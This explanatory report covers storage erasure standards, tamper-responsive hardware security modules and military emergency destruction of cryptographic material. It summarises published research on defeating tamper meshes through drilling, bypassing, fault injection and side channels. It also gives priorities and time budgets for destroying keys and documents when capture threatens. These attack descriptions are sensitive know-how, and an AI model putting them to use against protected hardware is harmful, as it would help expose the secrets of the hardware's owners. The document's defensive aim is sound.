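NIST's guidelines are the standard reference on erasing storage for US civilian agencies, and many companies follow them too. The current edition is Special Publication 800-88 Revision 2, which Chandramouli and Hibbard completed in September 2025. Its July 2025 draft distinguishes three levels of erasure. "Clearing" a drive means overwriting or resetting it through its normal connection, which protects against simple recovery tools. "Purging" makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory but leaves the drive potentially usable. "Destroying" gives the same protection and makes the drive unusable. Cryptographic erasure counts as purging if its conditions are met.

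Several of the draft's recommendations contradict common habits. Some people still overwrite hard disks many times, up to 39 in some schemes, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because the extra passes add very little. A strong magnet is unlikely to erase anything from a flash drive, since flash doesn't store data magnetically. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts that a laboratory can read. Even shredding is suitable only for the least sensitive data, because each fragment of a modern drive holds so much.

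The final edition of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) leaves most technical details to other standards but expands the advice on cryptographic erasure, according to NIST's announcement. It now refers to an international standard for zeroizing keys and explains when an owner may use the method even though someone else manages the keys. BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, reports that the edition calls for ciphers and keys of at least 128-bit strength and for detailed records of each erasure.

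By law, the guidelines do not apply to US national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, and the NSA has its own manual for those systems. The guidelines also assume an orderly disposal, in which someone can read error messages, repeat a failed erasure and fill in a certificate. A crew facing capture may not be able to do all this, but it can follow the order Chandramouli and Hibbard propose for an office, which is to erase a drive's key at the user's desk before sending the drive away for full treatment. The crew can erase the keys immediately, then use whatever time remains to overwrite or smash the drives.

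### Encrypted data that a captor keeps

The second step matters because a captor can store the ciphertext for decades. In December 2026 the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. It urged the operators of sensitive US systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The advisory followed private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

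Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so the statement does not show that disk encryption is at risk.

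Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem concerned RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Computers use these mainly to exchange keys and sign messages, whereas drives generally encrypt their contents with ciphers such as AES. If Prince is right, a captured drive could still be exposed indirectly. Suppose headquarters sent the drive's key to a ship over a link protected by RSA, and the captor recorded the transmission. Once the captor can break RSA, he can recover the key and read the drive, even if the crew completely erased their own copy.

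If someone finds a weakness in the cipher, the owner can re-encrypt the data he still has, but not the copy the captor holds. A cipher that stays secure for thirty years is therefore inadequate for the design of a submarine that will serve for forty. Data that the crew has completely overwritten does not carry this risk, because it is no longer on the drive to be decrypted.

### How erasure goes wrong

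A crew that erases all its keys too early cannot send a last message, which may be needed to tell headquarters that capture is imminent and which keys to replace. Suppose a radio holds today's key and those for the next 29 days. The operator should be able to erase the 29 future keys at the first alarm, report the situation under today's key, and then erase that key too. If the enemy interrupts the report, they get only today's key. If the radio has only one switch that erases everything, the operator must choose between reporting and protecting all 30 keys.

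Loss of power can interrupt an erasure. A crash that cuts the electricity 50 seconds into the 200-second example leaves 750 gigabytes untouched, and even a key in flash memory survives if the drive has no power to erase it. Because overwriting a 32-byte key takes very little energy, a designer can give the erasing circuit its own small battery or capacitor. Overwriting a whole drive would need a much larger backup supply.

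Forgotten copies are harder to eliminate through device design because they are often outside the device. Examples are a backup in a safe, a sleeping laptop with its disk key in memory, and a spare key loader in somebody's pocket. The only remedy is a list of every copy, drawn up before the emergency and kept current.

Erasure can also happen by accident, when a battery dies, someone presses the wrong switch, or a hard landing sets off a tamper sensor. A radio operator then has no secure communications until a new key arrives, which in battle may be worse than the risk of capture. If a drive erases the only copy of its key, its data can't be recovered. The owner can keep a second copy at headquarters, but the security of the drive then depends on headquarters keeping that copy safe.

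Suppose an army has 1,000 radios, each with a sensor that erases the radio's key by mistake once in ten years on average. That makes 100 accidental erasures a year. If the enemy captures one radio a year, there will be 100 false erasures for every useful one, and some operators will be tempted to disable the sensor.

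## Enclosures that detect intrusion and erase their secrets

A device that erases its own keys when someone tries to open it does not need an operator who is alive, awake and close enough to press an erase switch when the captor arrives. Armed forces publish little about how their versions work, but banks and cloud companies use a well-documented commercial equivalent, the hardware security module (HSM). This is a small sealed computer that stores keys and does the encrypting and signing itself, so the keys never leave it in readable form.

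Designers can protect a device against opening in three ways, and an HSM usually combines them. A tamper-evident device shows that somebody opened it. Nuclear inspectors, for example, record the random scratches on a metal seal when they attach it, then check them in a laboratory afterwards. This helps against a spy who borrows a cipher machine overnight, but not against a captor who keeps it. A tamper-resistant device is hard to open, like a safe. Boak said in a 1973 lecture that even the best safes would withstand an expert using brute force for only several minutes. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites the lecture and points out that steel has not become much harder since. A tamper-responsive device detects the opening and acts, usually by zeroizing its keys.

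### Inside an IBM coprocessor

IBM has made tamper-responsive cards for servers since 1997. The original, the 4758, received the first certificate at the highest level of the US government's standard in November 1998, according to IBM. IBM (2023) describes the defences of a recent successor, the 4770, in a public security policy.

The main barrier is an envelope with a mesh of fine conducting tracks. Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, describe the one around an earlier model, the 4765. It is a flexible plastic sheet wrapped around the electronics to block every angle of approach. The tracks wind back and forth on four layers with no visible gaps, and on the finest layer they are at most 300 micrometres apart, about the thickness of three sheets of paper. The layout varies from card to card, so a captor who has mapped one mesh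 doesn't know where the tracks run in the next. The manufacturer then embeds the envelope in opaque resin that is hard to remove with tools or solvents, a process called potting.

The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. A track that is only nicked by a drill may still conduct, so the hole must cut right through at least one track wherever it lands. If tracks of width *w* lie side by side with no gaps, a hole of diameter 2*w* will always cut through one. If gaps of width *w* separate them, the hole must be 3*w* across. A standard for payment terminals specifies tracks about 150 micrometres wide, so a mesh with no gaps is certain to detect a 300-micrometre hole.

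Other sensors measure temperature and voltage. The 4770 has two sets of limits. Beyond the milder ones the card stops working until conditions return to normal, and beyond the severe ones it erases its secrets:

| Condition | Card pauses | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | below 0 °C | below −38 °C |
| Heat | above 83 °C | above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply too high | above 5.89 V | above 6.28 V |
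| Battery too low | – | below 2.4 V |

A failed air conditioner therefore interrupts the service without destroying the keys. The lower temperature limit matters because cold memory keeps its contents longer after losing power. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the 4758 also erased its secrets if it detected radiation.

### From the first cut to the erased key

Suppose a captor pulls the card out of its server and takes it to a workshop. A battery on a small separate board keeps the monitoring circuit and the key memory running. He grinds away the resin, and nothing happens until his tool reaches the mesh and breaks a track, stopping the current in it. The monitoring circuit detects the break, and a controller overwrites the key memory. The card's application software is not involved, so a bug in it cannot delay the erasure.

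IBM says that clearing the key memory takes less than a millisecond. A drill that advances one millimetre a second would move less than a thousandth of a millimetre in that time, so the key is erased long before the drill reaches the chip that held it.

The card also keeps some long-term keys in flash memory, but it encrypts them with a key from the fast-erasing memory, so they become unreadable as soon as that memory is erased. The captor is left with ciphertext and a card that will never start again, because its start-up program needs the erased secrets. The owner can recover by loading a new card with a master key that several officers hold in separate parts.

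### What the enclosure has to withstand

Drilling is the most obvious attack on the mesh, but a captor with fine tools may instead look for a seam between two covers, bypass an area by connecting the tracks around it so that cutting it does not break the circuit, or try to disable the monitoring circuit first. A monitor that measures the mesh's resistance can in principle detect a bypass. But Götte and Scheuermann calculate that bypassing a 5-millimetre square in a mesh 10 centimetres on each side changes the resistance by only 0.25 percent. Copper's resistance changes by more than that when it warms by one degree, so the monitor has to distinguish a bypass from a small change in temperature.

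A captor could also destroy the erasing circuit with a hammer or a gun before it can act. Götte and Scheuermann recommend making this circuit tough enough to finish erasing, or making the key memory so brittle that it breaks first.

Cooling and radiation can affect what a memory chip retains. In fault injection, the attacker disturbs a chip, for example with an abnormal voltage or a laser, to cause an error such as skipping a password check. Voltage sensors help against this, as do duplicate circuits that compare their results.

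A side channel is information that leaks through power use, timing or radio emission while the device works. The captor may not need to touch the mesh to exploit one. Designers put filters on the power line, shield the case and keep the processor away from its walls. *Hacking the “unhackable” chips*, a newsletter post by it4sec, describes research in which attackers sent radio waves towards a protected device and learned from the reflections. A mesh that reacts only to damage would not detect this.

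Finally, a captor can study other units before he touches the one he wants. He can buy commercial modules and learn from each one he ruins. How much this helps depends on whether the secret is unique to one module or shared by many. Suppose practice has given him a 10 percent chance of opening a module without triggering the erasure. If he has captured a single module with a unique key, he has a 10 percent chance of getting that key. If he has captured 20 modules that all hold the same secret, such as the missile seeker's software, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. An enclosure therefore protects a unique key much better than it protects a design copied into every unit.

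Staat, Tobisch and colleagues knew of no public case of anyone defeating a state-of-the-art HSM when they wrote *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), but they cite researchers who used needles to get past the protection in two models of payment terminal and extract card data and PINs. The lack of published breaks is encouraging but weak evidence that HSMs are secure, because manufacturers and successful attackers keep as quiet about them as about military anti-tamper measures.

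### What a certificate covers

Buyers who can't test a module themselves rely on certificates. The US standard for cryptographic modules is FIPS 140-3, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Both define four levels of physical security:

- Level 1 requires ordinary commercial-quality components and casing, with no seals or sensors.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as a seal or coating that shows damage, and an opaque case.
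- Level 3 requires a strong case or hard coating, and a circuit that erases the secrets when someone opens a cover or door.
- Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction and triggers immediate erasure. The module must also react to extreme temperatures and voltages and resist fault injection.

Staat and colleagues give examples of Level 3 and Level 4 physical security, both certified under the previous version, FIPS 140-2. The Level 3 example, an Amazon module, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal tamper switch. A switch under a cover does not react if someone cuts through the side of the case. The Level 4 example, IBM's 4767, has a mesh envelope with voltage and temperature sensors.

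Modules certified at the same level can differ greatly. Immler and colleagues compared IBM's envelope with a module from HP Atalla, which had two rigid covers and a single loop of track. Its tracks and gaps were each one millimetre wide, so by the 3*w* rule it was certain to detect only holes of three millimetres or more. HP Atalla nevertheless had certificates for this design at both Level 3 and Level 4. The only apparent difference was that the Level 4 version also erased its secrets outside a certain temperature range.

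A certificate applies only to the hardware and firmware the laboratory tested, and it may leave out whole types of attack. IBM's policy for the 4770 marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable, although the card has an overall rating of Level 4. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, FIPS 140-2 did not require tests against non-invasive attacks, such as side-channel attacks, and FIPS 140-3 adds these tests at the higher levels.

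Above all, a FIPS level does not measure how long an attack by a capable laboratory would take. An owner of lasting secrets needs an estimate of that time, which is the delay D in the missile example. Some other certification schemes come closer to providing one, because their evaluators award points for the effort an attack takes. Under those schemes, a hole in the mesh counts as a successful attack only if the evaluator can use it to get something out. Immler and colleagues think some attack will always be possible and the only question is how much effort it takes.

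FIPS 140-2 certificates have now lost most of their value for new purchases. CMVP, the program that validates modules for the United States and Canada, set 21 September 2026 as the last day federal agencies could treat them as current. Under its rule, the certificates then move to a "Historical" list, and agencies may use the modules only in existing systems. This applies to every level, including the 4770's Level 4 certificate. Certificates can also lapse individually. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for IBM's 4769, is on the Historical list "due to sunsetting", which means the certificate expired, not that anyone broke the card's security.

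*FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date*, from the supplier AMP Inc., stresses that existing equipment does not automatically become unusable. Its physical protection is the same as before the deadline. But a buyer who wants a current Level 4 certificate may have fewer modules to choose from. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, for instance, promoted a module that was still going through validation.

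### The costs of a sealed module

The monitoring circuit has to run from the day it leaves the factory, including in transit and in storage. If the battery ran out, nobody could be sure that the card had not been opened, so the card treats a nearly flat battery as an attack. IBM tells owners to check for a low-battery warning as often as possible. HP Atalla's module used ten batteries. An army that stored such devices for ten years would have to maintain the batteries throughout, or else load new keys and perhaps buy new modules when it needed the devices.

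Heat, cold or vibration in transit could also set off the sensors, so manufacturers typically send these modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified its 4765 for operation between 10 and 35 °C, which suits a server room but not a vehicle in the desert.

The resin and the mesh also trap heat. Götte and Scheuermann estimate the effect for a processor that loses its heat through a 5-by-5-centimetre layer of resin 5 millimetres thick. Even a resin made to conduct heat has a conductivity of only about 1 watt per metre per degree, so the thermal resistance is

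0.005 m ÷ (1 W/(m·°C) × 0.0025 m²) = 2 °C per watt.

If the processor is allowed to run 60 °C hotter than the air, it can use up to 30 watts. With an ordinary heatsink and fan, which have a resistance of about 0.1 °C per watt, the limit would be 600 watts. The comparison is theoretical, but commercial products do seem to be slow. One of the best modules from Thales, a large manufacturer, could produce 20,000 digital signatures of a common type per second, while a single core of a laptop processor produced 36,000.

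Technicians cannot repair a potted card because opening it triggers the same response as an attack. If a component wears out or a false alarm occurs, the owner loses the whole card. Banks and cloud companies can accept this loss because they keep copies of their keys in several modules at different sites, but a patrol with one radio has no backup.

### Enclosures that generate the key

The battery preserves and protects a key while the device is off. Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery for this, because the device calculates the key from the cover each time it starts instead of storing it.

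The cover is a flexible circuit board with a fine mesh of electrodes. Small variations in manufacturing give each pair of electrodes a slightly different capacitance (the charge they hold per volt). Engineers call an object with such a random fingerprint a physical unclonable function (PUF). At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances, derives a key from them, uses it to encrypt the device's secrets, and then discards the key. It keeps only "helper data" for correcting small measurement errors later.

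When the owner switches the device on, the circuit first checks the mesh for breaks and short circuits. It then repeats the capacitance measurement, uses the helper data to recover the key, and decrypts the secrets. If someone has drilled through the cover since the earlier measurement, the capacitances have changed and the calculation no longer gives the right key. After decrypting the secrets, the circuit monitors the mesh continuously, as a conventional module does.

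Heat, moisture and age also change the capacitances. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma". The error correction has to tolerate the change caused by a warm day, but it then also tolerates any hole that changes the capacitances by no more than that. If the designers allow too little variation, the owner loses his data when the weather changes.

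Immler and colleagues made 115 covers, compared their fingerprints, and tried physical attacks and environmental tests on the design. They concluded that the results supported the design. However, they aimed only for protection comparable to Level 3 and considered only holes of at least 300 micrometres. A captor could also work for months on the cover of a device that is switched off, since no alarm is running. The tests show that the idea is practical, but not that it would stop a government laboratory.

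Enclosures that need no battery have an advantage for equipment that spends years in storage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring such enclosures for AI hardware.

### Rotating enclosures

To avoid both the expensive mesh and the trapped heat, Götte and Scheuermann put a coarse, cheap mesh on a frame that spins around a stationary computer. Because the mesh only has to sweep past every point once per turn, it can have gaps that let cooling air through.

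A captor has to stop the mesh or work on it while it moves. To detect braking, the rotating part carries an accelerometer, a sensor that measures the outward pull. At a distance r from the axis and a rotation rate ω, the acceleration is

a = ω²r.

At 1,000 turns a minute, ω is about 105 radians a second, so a sensor 10 centimetres from the axis measures an acceleration of about 1,100 m/s², or 110 times gravity. If someone slows the rotor to half speed, the reading falls to a quarter of that, a drop even a cheap sensor can easily detect. False alarms from shaking should be rare, since the ground in the 2011 Tohoku earthquake accelerated at only about 0.3 times gravity.

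A machine would have to turn with the mesh to work on it. To stay over the same 5-millimetre patch of a mesh with a 10-centimetre radius for ten seconds, the machine would have to match the mesh's speed to within about 0.05 turns a minute. Its tools would also have to work under the same very high acceleration as the mesh.

The prototype used ordinary circuit boards, a hobby drone motor and a lamp that powered solar cells on the rotor. It exceeded 1,000 turns a minute after its makers clamped it to a workbench to control the vibration. After correction, the readings of a car-industry accelerometer closely matched the theory, and errors reached 8 percent only at very low speeds, which confirms that the braking sensor works. No independent team attacked the prototype, and it has a weak spot where the shaft passes through the mesh, because the surface there moves slowly.

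A technician authorised by the operator could stop such a module, replace a bearing and start it again. But the motor might use 10 watts, so a large laptop battery would keep it turning for only about ten hours. The design therefore suits a data centre better than a vehicle or a depot.

### Listening to the inside of a cabinet

It is difficult to wrap a mesh around something as large as a server. Staat and colleagues instead filled a metal case with radio waves. One antenna transmits a signal, and another receives it after it has bounced off the walls and components. A foreign object changes the reflections, so a monitor compares each measurement with a reference taken when the case was known to be intact. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the device erases its secrets.

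The researchers used a robot to push needles through holes drilled in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres once they were 16 millimetres deep. They then tested a running server for ten days as its workload and temperature varied, pushing a needle 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. With the threshold set to cause no false alarms, a laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108.

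These rates apply only to the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The lid had 170 holes through which a needle could enter, and the team left out nearly a third of them, mostly because the interior blocked the radio waves there. More antennas might help, but areas close to the walls would still be hard to cover. The team also did not test plastic tools, which would disturb the waves less than metal ones. The system was also slow, because each laboratory measurement took a quarter of a second and it averaged ten of them. An intruder might therefore have had more than two seconds before an alarm, and a computer can copy a key in far less time. The team had not tried to make the system fast.

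The original system used a 7-gigahertz range of frequencies, which may conflict with radio regulations. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) narrowed the range to 20 megahertz in a desktop computer, but the system could then miss 77 percent of thin needles. They therefore added a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can switch between two states, and searched for settings that made the measurements more useful.

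Their test with a cooling fan shows how closely false alarms and missed attacks are connected. The threshold is the largest difference they measured in the untouched computer, with the fan either off or on:

| Reflector settings | Fan during test | Threshold set with fan | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | off | off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | on | off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | on | on | 0% | 77% |
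| Optimised | on | off | 2% | 20% |
| Optimised | on | on | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the owner must either accept constant false alarms when the fan runs or raise the threshold and miss most of the needles. The optimised settings nearly remove the fan's effect but still miss about one needle in five, which is far too many for a device in the hands of a patient captor.

The reflectors also help against a captor who builds an exact copy of the computer, measures how his needle will change the signal, and transmits a second signal that cancels the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues used their measurements to simulate this attack and found that it could hide the needle if the attacker knew the reflector settings. If he did not, the monitor could still detect more than 90 percent of the needles at the most favourable frequencies. The settings work rather like a key, because the owner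 can change them and a captor cannot learn them by studying another unit. But in this prototype the measuring instrument and the reflector controls were outside the case, where a captor could have disconnected them.

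## Planning and carrying out emergency destruction

A sealed module can erase its own keys, but if capture threatens, people have to destroy the manuals, printed messages and ordinary electronics in the same room, usually with simple tools and little time. Armed forces call this emergency destruction and expect units to have a written plan for it. A US defense security checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026) rates the lack of a plan as a medium-severity fault.

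The most detailed public guidance is in the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), a manual for the people who look after keys and cipher machines.

### Before the emergency

Navy units must hold as little communications security (COMSEC) material as possible so that they have less to destroy in an emergency. They must also destroy used keys often and check at least once a year that they still need the rest of their material. They sort their keys by status, type and classification so that someone in a hurry can find the used ones without searching.

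The unit also needs an inventory that will survive the emergency. *Emergency Plan*, an Army training text, forbids staff to destroy the accountability records. Without them, nobody could work out afterwards what the captor has.

Staff can prepare bulky documents in advance. Only some pages of a cipher machine's maintenance manual show its secret circuits. Navy staff cut the upper left corner, including the binder hole, off each of those pages. In an emergency, they open the binder, push a metal rod through the remaining top-left holes, and shake the manual so that the sensitive pages fall out.

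The person who knows the material best should write the plan, and the commanding officer must approve it. People practise each other's duties as well as their own, in case someone is absent during an emergency. The Navy requires a drill every year and recommends one every quarter.

Navy Reserve Forces Command's *Emergency Action Plan for Classified Material and Communications Security Material* (2024) is an example of a finished plan, written for a vault at a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. It divides the work among cards that a coordinator hands out. Each card lists the people, tools and steps required and has a place to sign when the job is done. For example, one pair erases the keys in a network encryption device, takes the device out of its rack, and smashes it with a sledgehammer, hammer or axe. The sledgehammer and the lighters are kept in the vault.

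The same plan shows why people should rehearse. Its main text refers readers to enclosure 2 for the fire plan, but enclosure 2 is a blank form for recording drills, and the fire plan is enclosure 4. Several other references are wrong in the same way, and anyone who had walked through the plan with the document in hand would have noticed the errors.

The plan links each action to a level of threat. When a threat is possible, the unit reduces its holdings. When an attack is probable within one to several days, staff begin "precautionary destruction" of whatever they can work without. When an attack is imminent, they destroy everything.

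### What to destroy first

The Navy's manual has three priority lists. The following is a simplified version of the one for units short of people or equipment:

1. Used and current keys, including those stored in machines
2. Used tactical codes of lower classification
3. Maintenance manuals for cipher equipment, or at least their sensitive pages
4. General publications on COMSEC
5. Secret parts of the equipment
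6. Other maintenance manuals and secret operating instructions
7. Any other secret COMSEC material
8. Future keys shared by more than two stations, and unused copies of current keys shared by only two

The manual lists used keys before working cipher machines in the order of destruction. It gives no reason, but a captor can use old keys to decrypt recorded messages, and can't decrypt any with the machine alone. Keys are also small, so destroying them first hardly delays the rest.

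A unit can leave destroying future keys until later because headquarters can replace them before anyone uses them, provided it learns of the loss in time. Future keys rank much higher on the precautionary list, directly after used keys, which makes sense because a unit can work today without next month's keys.

Manuals have a higher priority for destruction than the machines they describe, probably because they save a captor the work of tracing the circuits. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls noticing a similar weakness in nuclear weapons around 1961. The armed forces' manuals and training courses described the weapons' circuits in extreme detail, so he examined two of the manuals to see what they revealed and how many copies there would be.

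If the unit has enough people and tools, separate teams destroy the keys, the documents and the equipment at the same time. The Army's ranking is similar. *Emergency Destruction*, another training text, lists nine priorities, with used and current keys first and the secret parts of equipment seventh.

These lists cover only COMSEC material. A unit that also collects signals intelligence has to rank its COMSEC and intelligence material together, and lasting secrets such as the source code on the EP-3's laptop would belong near the top.

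### The available tools

Hammers and axes need no electricity and work almost anywhere. They can stop a machine from working, but the second volume of Boak's lectures (1981) warns that a captor may still be able to reconstruct its circuits. Military equipment is also very hard to wreck. After a helicopter crashed in Vietnam and burned almost to slag, its voice encryption set ran perfectly once it was cleaned. The Navy accepts that crews in the field usually cannot destroy a machine beyond all analysis, and asks them to make it unusable and unrepairable.

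Shredders are slow with bulky documents, and some cut too coarsely. After the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the occupiers laboriously pieced together papers shredded by a machine that the NSA had rejected for its own use. The NSA's standard at the time allowed fragments of at most 1.2 by 13 millimetres, which turns one sheet of US letter paper into about 3,900 pieces. The NSA had chosen this size by instinct, but later checked it against computer methods for matching the edges of fragments.

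A disintegrator chops electronics as well as paper, but Boak noted that microchips were so small they often passed through unharmed. Such machines also need power, and some stopped during the Iranian crisis because the outside supply had been cut off.

Fire needs no machine, but it is unreliable, and in a closed vault it can kill the people who light it. Navy Reserve Forces Command treats burning as a last resort, and has staff drop papers loosely into a metal bin and stir them to keep the fire going. Even a purpose-built incinerator can fail. In the 1960s, the incinerator grate at Arlington Hall, an NSA site, burned through, and half-burned papers fell into the ash. Boak recounts that an investigator later found two mounds of this ash, each more than 100 yards long, with legible fragments of codes throughout.

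Incendiary devices burn much hotter. The Army's communications centre in Tehran was also a depot for them, so the staff piled their cipher material in a shed, covered it with about 300 devices, lit them and left. Flames rose hundreds of feet, and the NSA assumed that only slag remained. This method is practical in few places. In an embassy the whole building would burn, and when the Pueblo was captured the Navy did not allow such devices on its ships because of the fire risk.

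Throwing material overboard is quick if the crew can reach the side. But some cipher machines float, and submersibles can recover others from ever greater depths. Paper also survives in seawater. The NSA kept a copy of a manual in a tank of salt water for more than a year, with artificial waves for part of that time, and saw no appreciable damage. Codes recovered from the seabed decades after the Second World War were still perfectly legible. The Navy therefore has crews destroy what they can first and put anything that might float into weighted canvas bags. If a ship is sinking in US-controlled waters, crews may lock what is left in safes and let it go down with the ship.

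An aircraft has little room for tools. If an enemy is forcing it down, the crew erase the keys, tear up and scatter the paper, and smash whatever secret parts they can remove.

A crew may also have to keep the destruction hidden. The Navy's manual mentions situations in which visible destruction could provoke an attack. Smoke from burning documents could provoke one, but a crew can erase a key silently.

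### Building the destruction into the equipment

After the Iranian crisis, Boak wanted a button that would destroy a cipher machine at the last moment without hurting the person who pressed it. The NSA had already come close with a project called LOPPER, in which engineers put tiny explosive charges at critical points in a circuit. An outside voltage could set them off. Tests on circuit boards succeeded, but the NSA took the project no further. The charges would have raised the price of VINSON, the voice encryption set chosen to use them first, and might have delayed the set. Some people also doubted that anyone needed the feature.

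Supporters then proposed a small batch for dangerous posts, but were told that small batches cost too much. The price of each unit fell by 15 to 20 percent with every doubling of the number bought, and the posts that most needed the feature were too few to make it affordable. At 20 percent, equipping 100 machines instead of 6,400 means six fewer doublings, so each machine costs nearly four times as much (1 ÷ 0.8⁶).

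Nuclear weapons have built-in controls such as the permissive action link, which keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In June 1962, when the United States was stationing many nuclear weapons in allied countries, President Kennedy ordered these links for American weapons deployed in NATO. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) credits the links with delaying unauthorized use rather than preventing it.

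Some nuclear weapons also have a command disablement system, which a person activates to make the warhead inoperable by disabling essential parts non-violently, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Some have an automatic system as well, which damages critical parts when it detects tampering.

These controls are in service, but they are mainly meant to stop a captor from using the weapon, and he may still be able to study a disabled warhead. The controls can also get in the owner's way. Stevens explains that the coded switch should close as soon as possible after a valid order, so that the weapon is ready, while switches that prevent accidents should close as late as possible. Sandia, the laboratory that designed these devices, therefore kept the two kinds separate. Steven Bellovin writes on a Columbia University page that little is public about how the links work,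 so outsiders cannot judge how long one would delay a skilled captor.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, revived the idea of self-destructing hardware. FedScoop's *DARPA’s VAPR program* describes the goal as destroying electronics by remote command once they are no longer needed. The research company PARC built a chip on a sheet of stressed glass that shatters when triggered. According to The Register's *This new new chip will self-destruct in less than 10 seconds* (2015), DARPA paid $2 million towards the research, and the fragments are too small to reconstruct the chip from. Fortune (2015) put the whole program's budget at about $18 million.

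PARC demonstrated the chip several dozen times. PARC's *DARPA-Funded Vanishing Electronics Offers Commercial Promise in Personal Data Protection* describes how visitors pointed an ordinary laser pointer at a sensor, which set off a pulse of current that broke the glass. The demonstrations showed that the trigger works on a prototype, but none of these accounts reports that the chip went into service or tests what a laboratory could recover from the pieces. The chip would add little protection for keys, because a circuit can already erase them in less than a millisecond. It would be more useful for protecting a secret design, which cannot be erased.

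### A time budget

A planner can estimate in advance how much will survive. The figures in this example are invented because the Navy's plans do not give destruction rates.

A listening post has eight staff, who expect 30 minutes between the first sign of an attack and a break-in. The post holds 12 cipher machines, 40 secret circuit boards and 9,000 pages. The commander takes five minutes to confirm the threat, which leaves 25. One person erases the keys and then keeps the records, five remove and smash circuit boards, and two feed the shredders.

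| Material | Rate | Destroyed in 25 minutes | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in 12 machines | 15 seconds per machine | all 12, in 3 minutes | none |
| 40 circuit boards | 5 minutes per board for each of five people | 25 | 15 (38%) |
| 9,000 pages | 30 pages a minute for each of two shredders | 1,500 | 7,500 (83%) |

In general, if N is the number of items, r the rate of one tool, n the number of tools with someone to work them, W the warning and d the delay before the order, the share left over is

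1 − rn(W − d)/N,

or zero if the result is negative. For the pages, this is 1 − (30 × 2 × 25)/9,000, or 83 percent.

Even if the commander gives the order at once, 80 percent of the pages will survive. Extra people would help only if they had more machines, and the post would need 12 shredders to finish in time. It is far more effective to shred for two hours the day before as a precaution, which would remove 7,200 pages and leave only 300 after the 25 minutes of the emergency.

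Ranking the pages also helps. Suppose that 1,200 of the 9,000 are key lists or sensitive pages from manuals. If the staff shred those first, they finish them in 20 minutes, and the remaining pages are much less harmful. If they pick papers at random, they will destroy only about 200 of the 1,200 in that time. But if the power fails after ten minutes, they will have shredded only 600 pages, and even with a good ranking they will have to burn or tear up the other half of the sensitive pages by hand.

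### When to give the order

Destroying too early costs the unit its work and its secure communications, perhaps for a false alarm. If it destroys too late, some of the material survives. Suppose a commander can act now or wait ten minutes for better information. Let p be the chance that the attackers will get in, C the cost of destroying something needlessly, and G the extra loss from waiting if they do get in. Acting now is better if

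pG > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + G).

The threshold differs from item to item. For spare manuals, C might be 1 and G 19, so the staff should start shredding when the chance of a break-in exceeds 5 percent. For equipment in use, C and G might both be 20, which makes the threshold 50 percent. The key in the last working cipher machine takes only seconds to erase, so waiting adds little risk. With a C of 20 and a G of 1, the commander should keep the key until he is about 95 percent sure of a break-in.

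This explains why plans separate precautionary from complete destruction. It also shows a weakness in the priority list. Current keys are at the top, so a unit that follows the list strictly loses secure communications at the start of the emergency. The Navy's manual requires units to stop secure communications early enough to destroy the equipment thoroughly. Boak wanted the button because he preferred that the crew keep communicating until they had to leave.

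Keeping the last key is safe only if someone can still reach the switch. If gunfire or smoke might prevent that, G rises from 1 to perhaps 20, and the threshold falls from 95 to 50 percent. During the Iranian crisis, staff at one installation had to leave two types of cipher machine running with their keys inside.

The unit must also decide in advance who can give the order. At Navy Reserve Forces Command this is normally the commander or a designated staff officer, but the plan allows them to authorize the key managers to start without specific orders. This saves time when telephones fail but leads to more false alarms. The plan also puts people's safety above destruction, and the coordinator reads this rule aloud before work begins.

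Fear that equipment will be captured causes problems long before any emergency. The United States used to send its oldest and least sensitive cipher machines to dangerous posts, which left the staff with poor equipment in a crisis. The NSA also asked people who had come across its voice encryption sets in Southeast Asia whether worry about losing one restricted its use. About 8 percent answered "considerably" and 16 percent "moderately". People who leave a set behind to keep it from being captured may have to talk without encryption.

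### Checking and reporting

Staff should check each item before they leave. A light on a key loader flashes to confirm the erasure, but staff have to stir and examine paper in a bin. Two people sign for the work on most of the Navy Reserve's destruction cards, so that headquarters does not depend on one person's memory.

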